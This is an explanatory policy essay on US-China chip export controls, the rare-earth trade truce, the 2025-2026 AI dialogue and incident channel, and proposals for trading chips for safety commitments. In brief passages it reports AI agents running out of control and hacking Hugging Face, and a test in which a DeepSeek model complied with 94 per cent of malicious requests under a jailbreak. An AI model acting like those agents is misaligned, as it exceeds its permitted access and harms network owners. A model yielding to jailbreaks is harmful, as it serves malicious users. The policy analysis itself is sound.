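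Software is a large part of this. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is mature and familiar, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer and harder to maintain. Huawei has been developing software to run CUDA programs on its Ascend chips. Rhodium Group compares this with Huawei's phones, which ran Android apps until enough developers had written versions for Huawei's own operating system. If the same approach works for chips, the American advantage could shrink faster than one would expect from production figures.

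### Did the controls cause the substitution?

Critics of the controls say that Washington pushed China into replacing American chips. Rhodium Group writes that the controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, and thinks that keeping China dependent on American technology was arguably a workable strategy before then. Chinese companies have since had good reason to hedge, because in 2025 the H20 went from legal to restricted and back within about three months. In Copeland's terms, a company that bought H20s that August had no basis for expecting that it could buy more the following year.

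Supporters answer that Beijing had already decided to replace imported chips. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and published targets for replacing imported components in 2015. It also wrote the energy rules against the H20 while Washington still allowed the chip, and rationed the H200 after Washington had approved it. They argue that if American restrictions were the main cause, Beijing should have let companies resume buying once Washington loosened them. Chinese companies requested hundreds of thousands of chips, but their government refused most of the requests.

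Both accounts can be right, one about Beijing and the other about China's technology companies. Beijing wanted Chinese chips before 2022, but the companies had little reason to accept worse hardware for the sake of national policy until the controls gave them one. How much time this saved Huawei is unknown, because the controls also denied it the best foreign factories and machines.

There is better evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether the process can be reversed. Officials who favoured selling the H20 argued that Washington should keep offering chips slightly better than Huawei's so that Chinese developers would not switch. Rhodium Group objected that this rewards Beijing for backing Huawei, since each advance at Huawei forces Washington to release a better American chip. Within six months of that warning, Washington had moved from allowing sales of the H20 to allowing sales of the H200,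 but Beijing kept limiting purchases.

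## The trade truce and the US–China AI dialogue, 2025–2026

In 2025 the United States and China used tariffs and export controls against each other, and businesses in both countries suffered. The two governments agreed to a truce in South Korea that October, and the AI talks of 2026 grew out of the trade talks that maintained it. By early December 2026 the AI talks had produced a formal dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no known inspections and no limits on AI that either side could verify.

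### Magnets against chips

The United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent in April 2025, on top of 20 per cent it had already imposed over fentanyl. China matched the 125 per cent. Washington also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip that month, and in May it restricted the software that Chinese companies use to design chips.

China's most effective reply was to require export licences for seven rare earths. Officials granted the licences slowly, and carmakers began to run out of magnets within weeks. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week in May because it was short of magnets, and European factories also faced shortages.

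China's restrictions on rare earths did harm much faster than American restrictions on chips. A car factory stops when its magnets run out, whereas a Chinese AI developer that can't buy new Nvidia chips still has its old ones and falls behind over years. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the United States was highly sensitive to losing rare earths, even if China turns out to be more vulnerable to losing chips. Quick harm counts for more in a negotiation that has to finish within months. But that harm also gave American companies and their government a strong reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, so China's leverage will probably fade much as Washington's will.

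The two governments suspended most of the new tariffs in May, but the dispute over export controls resumed in the autumn. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. Beijing said it would review exports case by case if they were for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. This would have extended China's leverage from car factories to the chip industry that American AI depends on. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff.

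Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to ease the trade conflict. Trump agreed to lower tariffs. In exchange, Ganglani reports, Beijing agreed to crack down on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, resume buying American soybeans and pause rare-earth controls. Washington also suspended its new blacklist rule for a year. The two sides traded economic concessions, and the published terms included nothing about AI safety.

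The pause did not fully restore supplies. Almost eleven months later, the White House said the two sides were still working on rare earths "with the goal of ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A government that licenses exports can slow them without announcing it, so its partner cannot easily check whether it has kept a promise to stop applying pressure.

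### AI joins the trade talks

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). By July officials were planning a session for September. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that it would be the first official AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation. Diplomats and national security officials had led the 2024 Geneva talks.

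According to Asia Times (2026), some state media and commentators in China saw the plan as a sign of American weakness. They said that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, and that more export controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If Beijing's negotiators shared this view, they had reason to ask for something in return for attending, such as looser chip controls. The AI commitments that the two sides published include no such concession.

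Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September, three days before Xi arrived for a state visit. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The talks also covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the truce.

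Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that he had agreed with He on a formal AI dialogue with an emergency line for safety incidents. Bessent wanted the two sides to reach a common view of the main risks, including out-of-control AI agents and non-state hackers, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. The truce was due to end on 10 November, and Bessent would not yet say that they had agreed to extend it. By the end of Xi's visit, the two presidents had extended the truce by two months and announced the dialogue and the emergency line.

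### Two versions of one promise

The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, differ in only a few words.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
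| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term AI and prefers "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that both leaders agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The White House applies the term to all AI, whereas researchers usually reserve it for AI far beyond human ability. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could therefore argue that the system involved was not superintelligent.

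The American text would also allow an exchange in October, while the Chinese text requires it in November. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls the next meeting a "round", which suggests a formal session like the one in September. An "exchange" could be a conversation between the two presidents.

The trade commitments from the same visit were more precise. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two sides kept working on tariff cuts for roughly $30 billion of goods. For the AI commitments, an outsider could check only whether the next exchange took place.

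### What would count as an incident?

Neither text defines an incident. Stan reports that before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the published wording contains no such threshold. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models. As late as 17 November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

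The choice of threshold could decide whether a warning gets sent. In the CNBC interview, Bessent discussed a case in which AI agents ran out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, and he held OpenAI's managers responsible. If similar agents broke into a Chinese company's network, a warning could stop Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an attack by the US government. But it would also reveal that an American laboratory had lost control of its agents, and something about what they could do. An official applying a national security threshold might decide that one company's network was not important enough to report, but would probably have to report the break-in under Bessent's broader description.

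The US government would also have to know about the incident. American AI laboratories are private companies, so Washington could warn Beijing through the channel only after a company had noticed the problem and reported it. Slow reporting inside either country would limit the usefulness of a fast line between the governments.

The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking also set up a hotline, and by that December the two governments had announced agreed procedures for using it. No comparable procedures for the AI channel had appeared by mid-November 2026. The two sides may have agreed on some privately, since governments don't always publish how a crisis line works. At the September summit they also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but they have not said which line they would use for an AI incident involving their armed forces.

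### How far Washington wants the dialogue to go

Before meeting Xi, Trump wrote on social media that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). Xi urged safeguards and human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected "a globalist scheme of control" for AI. The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

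Taken literally, Kratsios's words rule out an international agency of the kind Belfield proposes, but not an agreement between two governments to inspect each other's data centres. Neither he nor Bessent has publicly called for such an agreement. This differs greatly from earlier cases. In the 1990s Washington wanted Beijing to end missile exports and had trouble getting it to do so. In 2026 Washington had leverage but made no public demand to see inside Chinese laboratories, so the dialogue can't show whether China would have refused. Xi's appeals for safeguards don't show this either, because he could make them without offering any access.

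### The distillation dispute

On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent met He Lifeng, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

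In talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. If the American official is right, China can gain some of the benefit of American chips without buying any, and Washington has less leverage from controlling chip sales than the figures for computing power imply.

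Distillation also complicates shared safety tests. Evaluators test a model by asking it large numbers of questions, which is also how a developer distils it. An American company would be nervous about letting Chinese evaluators question an unreleased model. The two governments could avoid this problem by each testing its own country's models and comparing only their methods, but each would then have to trust the other's results. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is close to this arrangement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers the speech.

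Asia Times had expected intellectual property to be near the top of the September agenda, but the AI commitments published that month don't mention it. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking does not clearly cover distillation, because a company that sells access to a model has agreed to give customers the model's answers, and the dispute is about what customers do with them. The accusation still did not stop the two governments from discussing AI risks in September, the same month they quarreled about AI companies.

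### A chip rule three days before the summit

The truce faced a harder test on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department issued a rule against two ways of getting round its chip controls. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, and data centre operators would need one to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

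Until then American rules had let Chinese companies rent Nvidia's most powerful chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*. Renting gave them computing power that Washington would not let them import. In principle it also suits a government that wants lasting leverage, because a data centre can end a rental at once, whereas a chip is hard to recall once sold. The Commerce Department said instead that it wanted to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to evade the existing controls.

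The next day China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists". It said the rule broke agreements between the two presidents, and it asked for talks. Ganglani calls the rule both a proposal and an expansion that had already happened. The difference matters because Beijing's threat depended on Washington going ahead.

The summit still went smoothly. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and the two talked for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The day after the summit, Bessent said that remote access to chips "has been curtailed", so Washington had evidently not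 backed down.

On 24 November 2026, a week after threatening countermeasures, China instead extended one of its concessions, the suspension of part of a 2024 export-control order. That part had in principle banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened checks on graphite. China first suspended it in November 2025 for about a year, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension will now last until 27 January 2027.

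China's extension of the suspension may look like restraint, because Beijing could have retaliated by letting the ban return. It may also have had little to do with the chip rule, since the presidents had extended the truce by two months in September and China extended the suspension by the same two months. Beijing can also use the new arrangement as a threat more easily than the old one. The truce expires on 10 January, and the ban on these minerals returns 17 days later unless Beijing acts. If the trade talks fail, China can therefore punish the United States by letting the suspension expire.

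### Did the AI dialogue meet in November?

No public report of a separate AI session in November is known. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI, and on 10 November he repeated that the summit would advance the dialogue. The published accounts of Shenzhen describe only what the presidents discussed, and they differ:

- Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what this meant, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
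- Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne.
- Xinhua's summary mentions neither point. It quotes only Xi's general appeal for coordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control.

Officials may have met privately, since Bessent travelled to China with Trump. The White House might also count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, which its wording would allow, but that conversation is harder to describe as the "next round" that China had announced. Neither side has published a definition of an incident, a plan for tests or a date for another meeting as a result of any talks between officials.

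The military promise is broader than the one Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Both governments published the 2024 promise, but the available Chinese account of Shenzhen leaves out the new one. The two governments also described China's missile pledge differently in 1991, and later argued for years about what it covered. Until Beijing confirms the new promise in its own words, Washington will have difficulty accusing China of breaking it.

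Trade officials did meet that month. The Board of Trade, which the two governments set up after the May summit to negotiate tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides may prefer to start with something relatively easy, and that farm trade is easier than AI or chips.

### What mutual leverage produced

The truce is good evidence that mutual leverage can restrain both sides. Each suspended certain tariffs or controls because the other did the same, and both have so far preferred to extend the truce rather than resume their 2025 dispute.

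An effect on AI is much harder to find. Judging by the published terms, neither side's trade depended on what it agreed about AI. In the acceptance rule, p therefore equals q, as it did under Biden's chip controls, and each government accepts only what its security gain justifies. A dialogue and an incident channel pass this test easily because each side decides what to reveal. The two delegations discussed AI and the truce in the same round of talks, so an unspoken exchange is possible, but no published account describes one.

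The truce probably helped mostly by giving the two governments reasons to meet. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and planned a fourth meeting in December, and officials who had to discuss tariffs anyway could add AI with little extra effort. The 2024 Geneva talks were not tied to a schedule like this, and no second round followed. Growing alarm about AI probably mattered too. The September announcement came after weeks of calls for stricter regulation by prominent people in technology and politics, and the risk of runaway agents had become concrete enough that a treasury secretary discussed it on television.

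Mutual leverage may even have made inspections less likely. If Washington threatened to cut off chips unless China admitted inspectors, Beijing could slow its rare-earth licences, which would hurt American factories long before the loss of chips hurt Chinese laboratories. Washington could make the threat only if it was prepared to accept that damage. When Congress threatened to expel Chinese companies from American stock exchanges in 2020, China had not yet shown that it could stop American car factories. Two states that can seriously harm each other may agree to keep trade out of their other disputes, which is good for both economies but removes the kind of pressure that opened Chinese audit files.

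### Trade officials in charge of AI talks

Placing the AI dialogue under the trade talks gives it some protection. China suspended nuclear arms talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and lost little by doing so. Cancelling a round of trade talks would set back Beijing's progress on tariffs, so it has more reason to keep attending. In November, the two presidents still discussed AI three days after a chip rule that Beijing called a breach of their agreements, which fits this argument. However, either side could keep the trade talks and quietly drop AI from the agenda.

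The truce's deadlines could also disrupt the dialogue. The presidents were expected to decide the truce's future at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Ganglani that the leaders might negotiate up to the 10 January deadline. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that the new chip rule, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington would strain relations. With so much to settle by January, officials can easily postpone the AI talks, which have no announced deadline after November. If the truce collapses, they may stop meeting altogether.

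Trade negotiators are also used to exchanging one concession for another. This could be useful if Washington decided to offer trade concessions for access to Chinese laboratories. The same habit could lead Beijing to suspend the AI dialogue in response to the next chip rule, or Washington to withhold testing methods until rare-earth shipments recovered. Taiwan remains a danger to the talks, whoever runs them. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations.

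The incident channel doesn't have to be as vulnerable to a lapse in the truce as the dialogue is. A warning about runaway agents can't wait for the next convenient meeting, as a discussion of testing methods can. The two governments could staff the channel with officials who stay on duty even if the truce lapses. Neither has said who staffs it, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone would answer on 11 January if the truce had lapsed the day before.

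## Should chip controls be traded for safety commitments?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to exchange chips for commitments on AI safety. Since May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to hold an AI dialogue, American analysts have argued about whether Washington should make that offer. Some would tighten the controls and still hold the talks, some would relax the controls in return for safety commitments, and others would keep chips out of the talks. They disagree partly about how much the controls have slowed China, and partly about what would make Beijing keep a promise.

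### Tighten the controls and keep talking

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire calls for "maximum pressure" alongside a narrow dialogue. McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. He argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, so it treats safety talks as a way to get technology. He estimates that China is eight months behind and thinks closing the loopholes in chip controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI itself and want an agreement that put even modest limits on it.

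This plan relies on the security a state gains from an agreement (s in the acceptance rule) and leaves trade out of the bargain. It resembles the 1987 deal in which Moscow accepted inspectors to get rid of the Pershing II missiles. The United States did remove those missiles, and McGuire's plan likewise works only if Washington is willing to limit its own AI after widening its lead. In September, however, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

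Beijing may also respond to a wider gap by building faster. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* points out that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind, and might do the same in AI. McGuire's own account supports this, since he reports that leading Chinese strategists think arms control concessions helped weaken the Soviet Union, which is a reason to refuse talks when weak. But he argues that China can't build fast enough, because this year it will make only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms. He also thinks it would be worse to let China catch up and hope it behaves, or to wait for an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis, which came nine months before the first nuclear hotline and test ban.

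McGuire is less convincing on verification. He says nobody could verify an agreement made now, but expects a weaker China to comply later because it would fear detection by superior American models. Better models might help analysts read satellite images or break into Chinese networks. But they wouldn't give inspectors access to data centres, and McGuire doesn't explain how they would expose a hidden training run.

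Anthropic's *2028* (2026) similarly argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies in both countries will release models faster and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It says a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set rules and leverage to make Beijing cooperate. Anthropic also says that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

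Those figures support the claim that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, but not the claim that a lead would make American companies cautious. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also racing one another, and slowing China wouldn't change that. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the controls it recommends, and the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily questions the company's motives in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026).

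Bessent makes a narrower claim. According to the news site Domino Theory, he told CNBC in May that the two sides would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States is. He didn't say how much of the lead came from export controls. The 2024 talks produced little even though the United States was ahead then too, so a lead alone is not enough to make talks productive.

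The case for controls also depends on how soon AI changes the balance of power. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* argues that armies and economies absorb new technology slowly, and that the important effects may be a decade or more away. By then, the controls might have helped China build an independent chip industry. Accepting that risk is reasonable for someone who expects the decisive period to be over by 2028, but if it comes in the late 2030s, controls now would use up American leverage too early.

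### Offer relief for a pact

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in 2022 but changed his mind after DeepSeek's success and a visit to China. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a podcast debate with McGuire, he says the controls leak and Chinese models are only three to six months behind. He thinks such a gap matters less than how quickly a country puts AI to use. He mainly objects that the controls made China an adversary when Washington could have recruited it to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. Domino Theory reports that he told The Wire China the controls were "an act of aggression" and that Washington shouldn't treat them as non-negotiable.

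Mallaby's priority is to limit powerful open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can shut the models off during an attack. By contrast, he says, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off the hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT in a cyberattack in Mexico. He thinks that if the two leading countries agreed on limits, they could impose them on everyone else. Other countries would get AI on condition that they used it safely, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear power to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

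Beijing might make concessions to have the controls lifted even if they failed to stop China from building good models, provided they made those models more expensive to build and run. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". But the concessions would have to come from Beijing, which has been turning away chips that Chinese companies wanted.

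Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that relief from chip controls may not stay valuable, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less hardware. Anthropic replies that finding those improvements also takes computing power, and that having more of it increases the benefit of each improvement. This is a good reason to think chips will keep some bargaining value, but not to think Beijing will prefer American ones.

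McGuire's stronger objection to Mallaby is that no government wants terrorists to have an AI system that designs biological weapons, so Washington should not have to trade away chip controls for China's help in preventing it. He cites the United States and Russia, which quietly cooperated on locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons while they were rivals in nearly everything else. China joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, which suggests that Mallaby's model could take a long time to work.

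Limiting open-weight models would be a concession for China. Almost all Chinese models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that China uses them to embed its technology at home and abroad. China would see pressure to restrict them as a way to hold back its companies. Looser chip controls in return might overcome that objection. China may now ask for less, since Anthropic notes that Chinese laboratories have begun keeping their best models to themselves. The United States would also have to change its policy, because its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models.

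### When pressure discredits the subject

In a post quoted by Domino Theory, Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, criticizes Anthropic for not explaining why safety cooperation would survive "sharper competitive denial". He argues that if Americans publicly say Chinese AI depends on theft and loopholes, Chinese engineers and officials will be less willing to discuss safety with them.

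Some Chinese commentary supports him. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to a column in Jewish World Review. A former Biden official says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first gave American requests for AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about export controls.

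But China did attend the Geneva talks in 2024, and in 2026 it kept talking after Washington had accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation and tightened the chip rules again. So Triolo's argument has to be that pressure makes the talks less useful, not that it ends them. That is plausible but hard to test from outside. One sign of how useful the talks are would be whether Beijing sends people who run model tests or people who draft communiqués.

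Denying China chips gives Washington at least some months of lead, whereas public accusations gain little unless they persuade allies or Congress to act. Washington could keep every export control while dropping the claim that Chinese laboratories only copy. Triolo's argument is much stronger against the rhetoric than against the controls. Easing the controls now might not restore much trust, since Beijing has lived with them since 2022 and would expect them to return.

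### Keep chips out of the safety talks

Several writers would rather not bargain at all. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its AI safer for its own reasons and tells the other some of what it has learned. For example, he thinks Washington should be willing to share, even with an adversary, a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. He insists that China must not use dialogue with the United States to get looser chip controls in return for doing more on safety. He argues that half-hearted safety work done as a favour to a foreign government won't succeed, and that Washington should walk away if that is all Beijing offers.

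MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and specifically reject trading chips for limits on open models. They also say Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. Their model is the 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Each side already thought this wise, so they had only to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement. McGuire also wants export controls kept off the agenda, but he would tighten them in the meantime, and Beijing may not see that as keeping the two subjects separate.

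The Chinese version of this position is harder to find. When the Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao explained why earlier cooperation had been shallow, he didn't mention chips. At Geneva, Chinese officials complained about the controls, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Beijing as treating the AI dialogue as one support for the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks. A government with that view won't easily agree to discuss chips separately from AI safety. But Beijing has its own reason to keep them somewhat separate, because it doesn't want Washington to use safety as a new argument for export controls.

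Parallel action can deliver only what each side already finds worthwhile. Sheehan accepts this limit and says that parallel action may prove insufficient. He doesn't think binding agreements are possible at present, but he expects talks at least to show whether the other side understands the risks. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, says in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talks reveal where Chinese AI is going and what its vulnerabilities are, and she mentions exploiting them. Officials in Beijing can read her remarks, and even talks can carry some of the security risk that makes governments refuse inspectors.

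A bargain can work on a reluctant government if outsiders can see whether it has kept its promise. Beijing opened its audit files in 2022 to save its companies' American listings, though its view of American accounting rules probably hadn't improved. But Sheehan is right that a bargain can't secure diligence. If China agreed to test its models more carefully in return for chips, it could run the tests badly and nobody in Washington would know.

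### Leverage over partners

The United States has traded chips for concessions before, but with countries other than China. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes three competing visions of American export strategy, which a later Carnegie article summarises as control, promotion and leverage. Control means keeping powerful AI at home, promotion means selling as much as possible, and leverage means using access to get concessions from the buyer.

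Biden's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 tried to combine chip controls with safety commitments. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, while states under arms embargoes, such as China, could not buy them at all. A large middle group faced caps. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), each country in that group could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Trump dropped the rule that May in favour of individual deals.

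The best-known bargain is between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, which has plenty of money and energy but no advanced chip industry. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, sold its investments in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under security assurances that the two governments had helped to arrange. In May 2025 the Emirates promised to align their national security rules with American ones and to stop chips from being diverted to others, and the two countries announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

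This is a real exchange, and the acceptance rule makes it easy to understand. The Emirates valued the chips highly because Huawei could not supply substitutes in large numbers. The concessions did little to weaken the Emirates' security, since they mostly concerned its ties to a third country. Abu Dhabi also relies on American military protection, so it had less reason to fear that conceding once would lead a hostile state to demand more.

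None of this is true of China. Washington would be asking Beijing to expose its own laboratories, and Beijing expects further conflict and has a chip industry to fall back on. Even in the easier case, Carnegie notes, the Microsoft deal took months, and the Biden administration failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government. Carnegie also warns that Washington could ask for too little, selling a strategic technology for soybean purchases, or demand so much that buyers turn to China.

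The Emirati bargain was carried out in stages, an approach that could still be useful with a rival. G42 took visible steps before the largest shipments, and Washington licensed the chips in limited amounts, so each side could see some of what it was getting before it gave more.

"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, would turn such bargains into a general policy. It is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to offer civilian nuclear technology to other countries. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other members, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undermining them. Like the members-only chip treaties described earlier, the proposal would give members less leverage over China than over countries that can't make chips. The best response to this objection is that members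 would accept the rules themselves, so they could at least ask Beijing to meet the same standard as Washington.

### What each side could take back

A trade with China would have to survive a breach by either side. If China broke its commitments, Washington could stop selling chips, but China would keep those it had, and McGuire estimates a cut-off would take a few years to have its full effect. A remote kill switch would work faster, but Beijing has already treated the possibility of one as a reason to discourage purchases.

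Access to models and rented computing power can end much faster. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the June 2026 order to Anthropic that a producing state can withdraw a model within days. McGuire similarly argues that American cloud providers could shut off Chinese companies that train on their servers. Mallaby asks how a provider would know which accounts to close if the customers use front companies. Open, licensed rentals would solve most of that problem.

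However, rental is attractive to Washington because it could be ended overnight, and the same feature makes it unattractive to Beijing, which would be paying for it. Ending a rental would also stop only future training runs, and China would keep any model it had already trained.

China's possible concessions vary at least as much in how well outsiders could check them:

- A promise not to publish the weights of very dangerous models is the easiest to check, because publication is public. Outsiders can also test a model once it is available. In July 2026 British and American government institutes published a cybersecurity assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a week after its launch and four days before the deadline for releasing its weights.
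- Auditors could check imported chips against the suppliers' records, which don't cover chips made in China.
- Beijing could share results from the testing and registration that it already requires of Chinese developers. This would be useful, but Washington couldn't tell whether the results were complete.
- A limit on the largest training runs would matter most, and would need the sort of monitoring that neither country has yet accepted.

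An observer would notice a breach of the first promise immediately, but by then anyone could have downloaded the model. Agreed testing before release would help, and it is close to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent has said he expects.

### A staged exchange

People usually trade in small amounts with partners they don't trust. The table illustrates how this might work with chips, though neither government has proposed such an arrangement.

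| Stage | China | United States | What each can't recover if the deal ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withholds the weights of models above an agreed danger level | Does the same, and licenses a fixed amount of rented computing abroad | China loses some influence from open models. The United States can't take back models already trained |
| 2 | Lets auditors count the chips it imports under the deal | Licenses 50,000 chips a year | China has revealed where those chips are. The United States can't recall them |
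| 3 | Accepts joint tests of its most capable models | Accepts the same tests, and raises the yearly number | Each has learned something about the other's models |

Carrying out the deal in stages limits the damage from a breach. If the chips were H200s and China broke the deal after receiving the first 50,000, it would keep about 6 per cent as much processing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Washington could tolerate that loss. China would take its most revealing step last, after seeing whether the chips arrive.

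If the deal covered a fixed total of chips, China would have no further reason to admit auditors once the last batch arrived, and Washington would know this from the start. A yearly quota with no final batch avoids this problem, and it works better for chips than for most goods because data centres have to replace them every few years. For example, if China values each year's chips at 10 and the burden of complying at 6, and refusal would end the supply, it would keep complying as long as it sees more than a 60 per cent chance that the next batch will come.

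Beijing would be hard to persuade that the chance is that high. In early December 2026 Congress was close to banning sales of Blackwell-class chips, and a future president could cancel the quota. Bessent, the official in charge of the talks, also does not control the licences. During the May summit, news broke that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. Bessent said he knew nothing about it and that the Commerce Department made those decisions, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

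Choosing what to offer China is even harder. Washington already licenses H200s without asking for any safety commitment, and Beijing rejects most of them. Beijing might want the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China, but the coming ban would cover chips of that class. China would probably value chipmaking machines most, because they would free it from needing American chips. But that independence would end the leverage that the exchange depends on.

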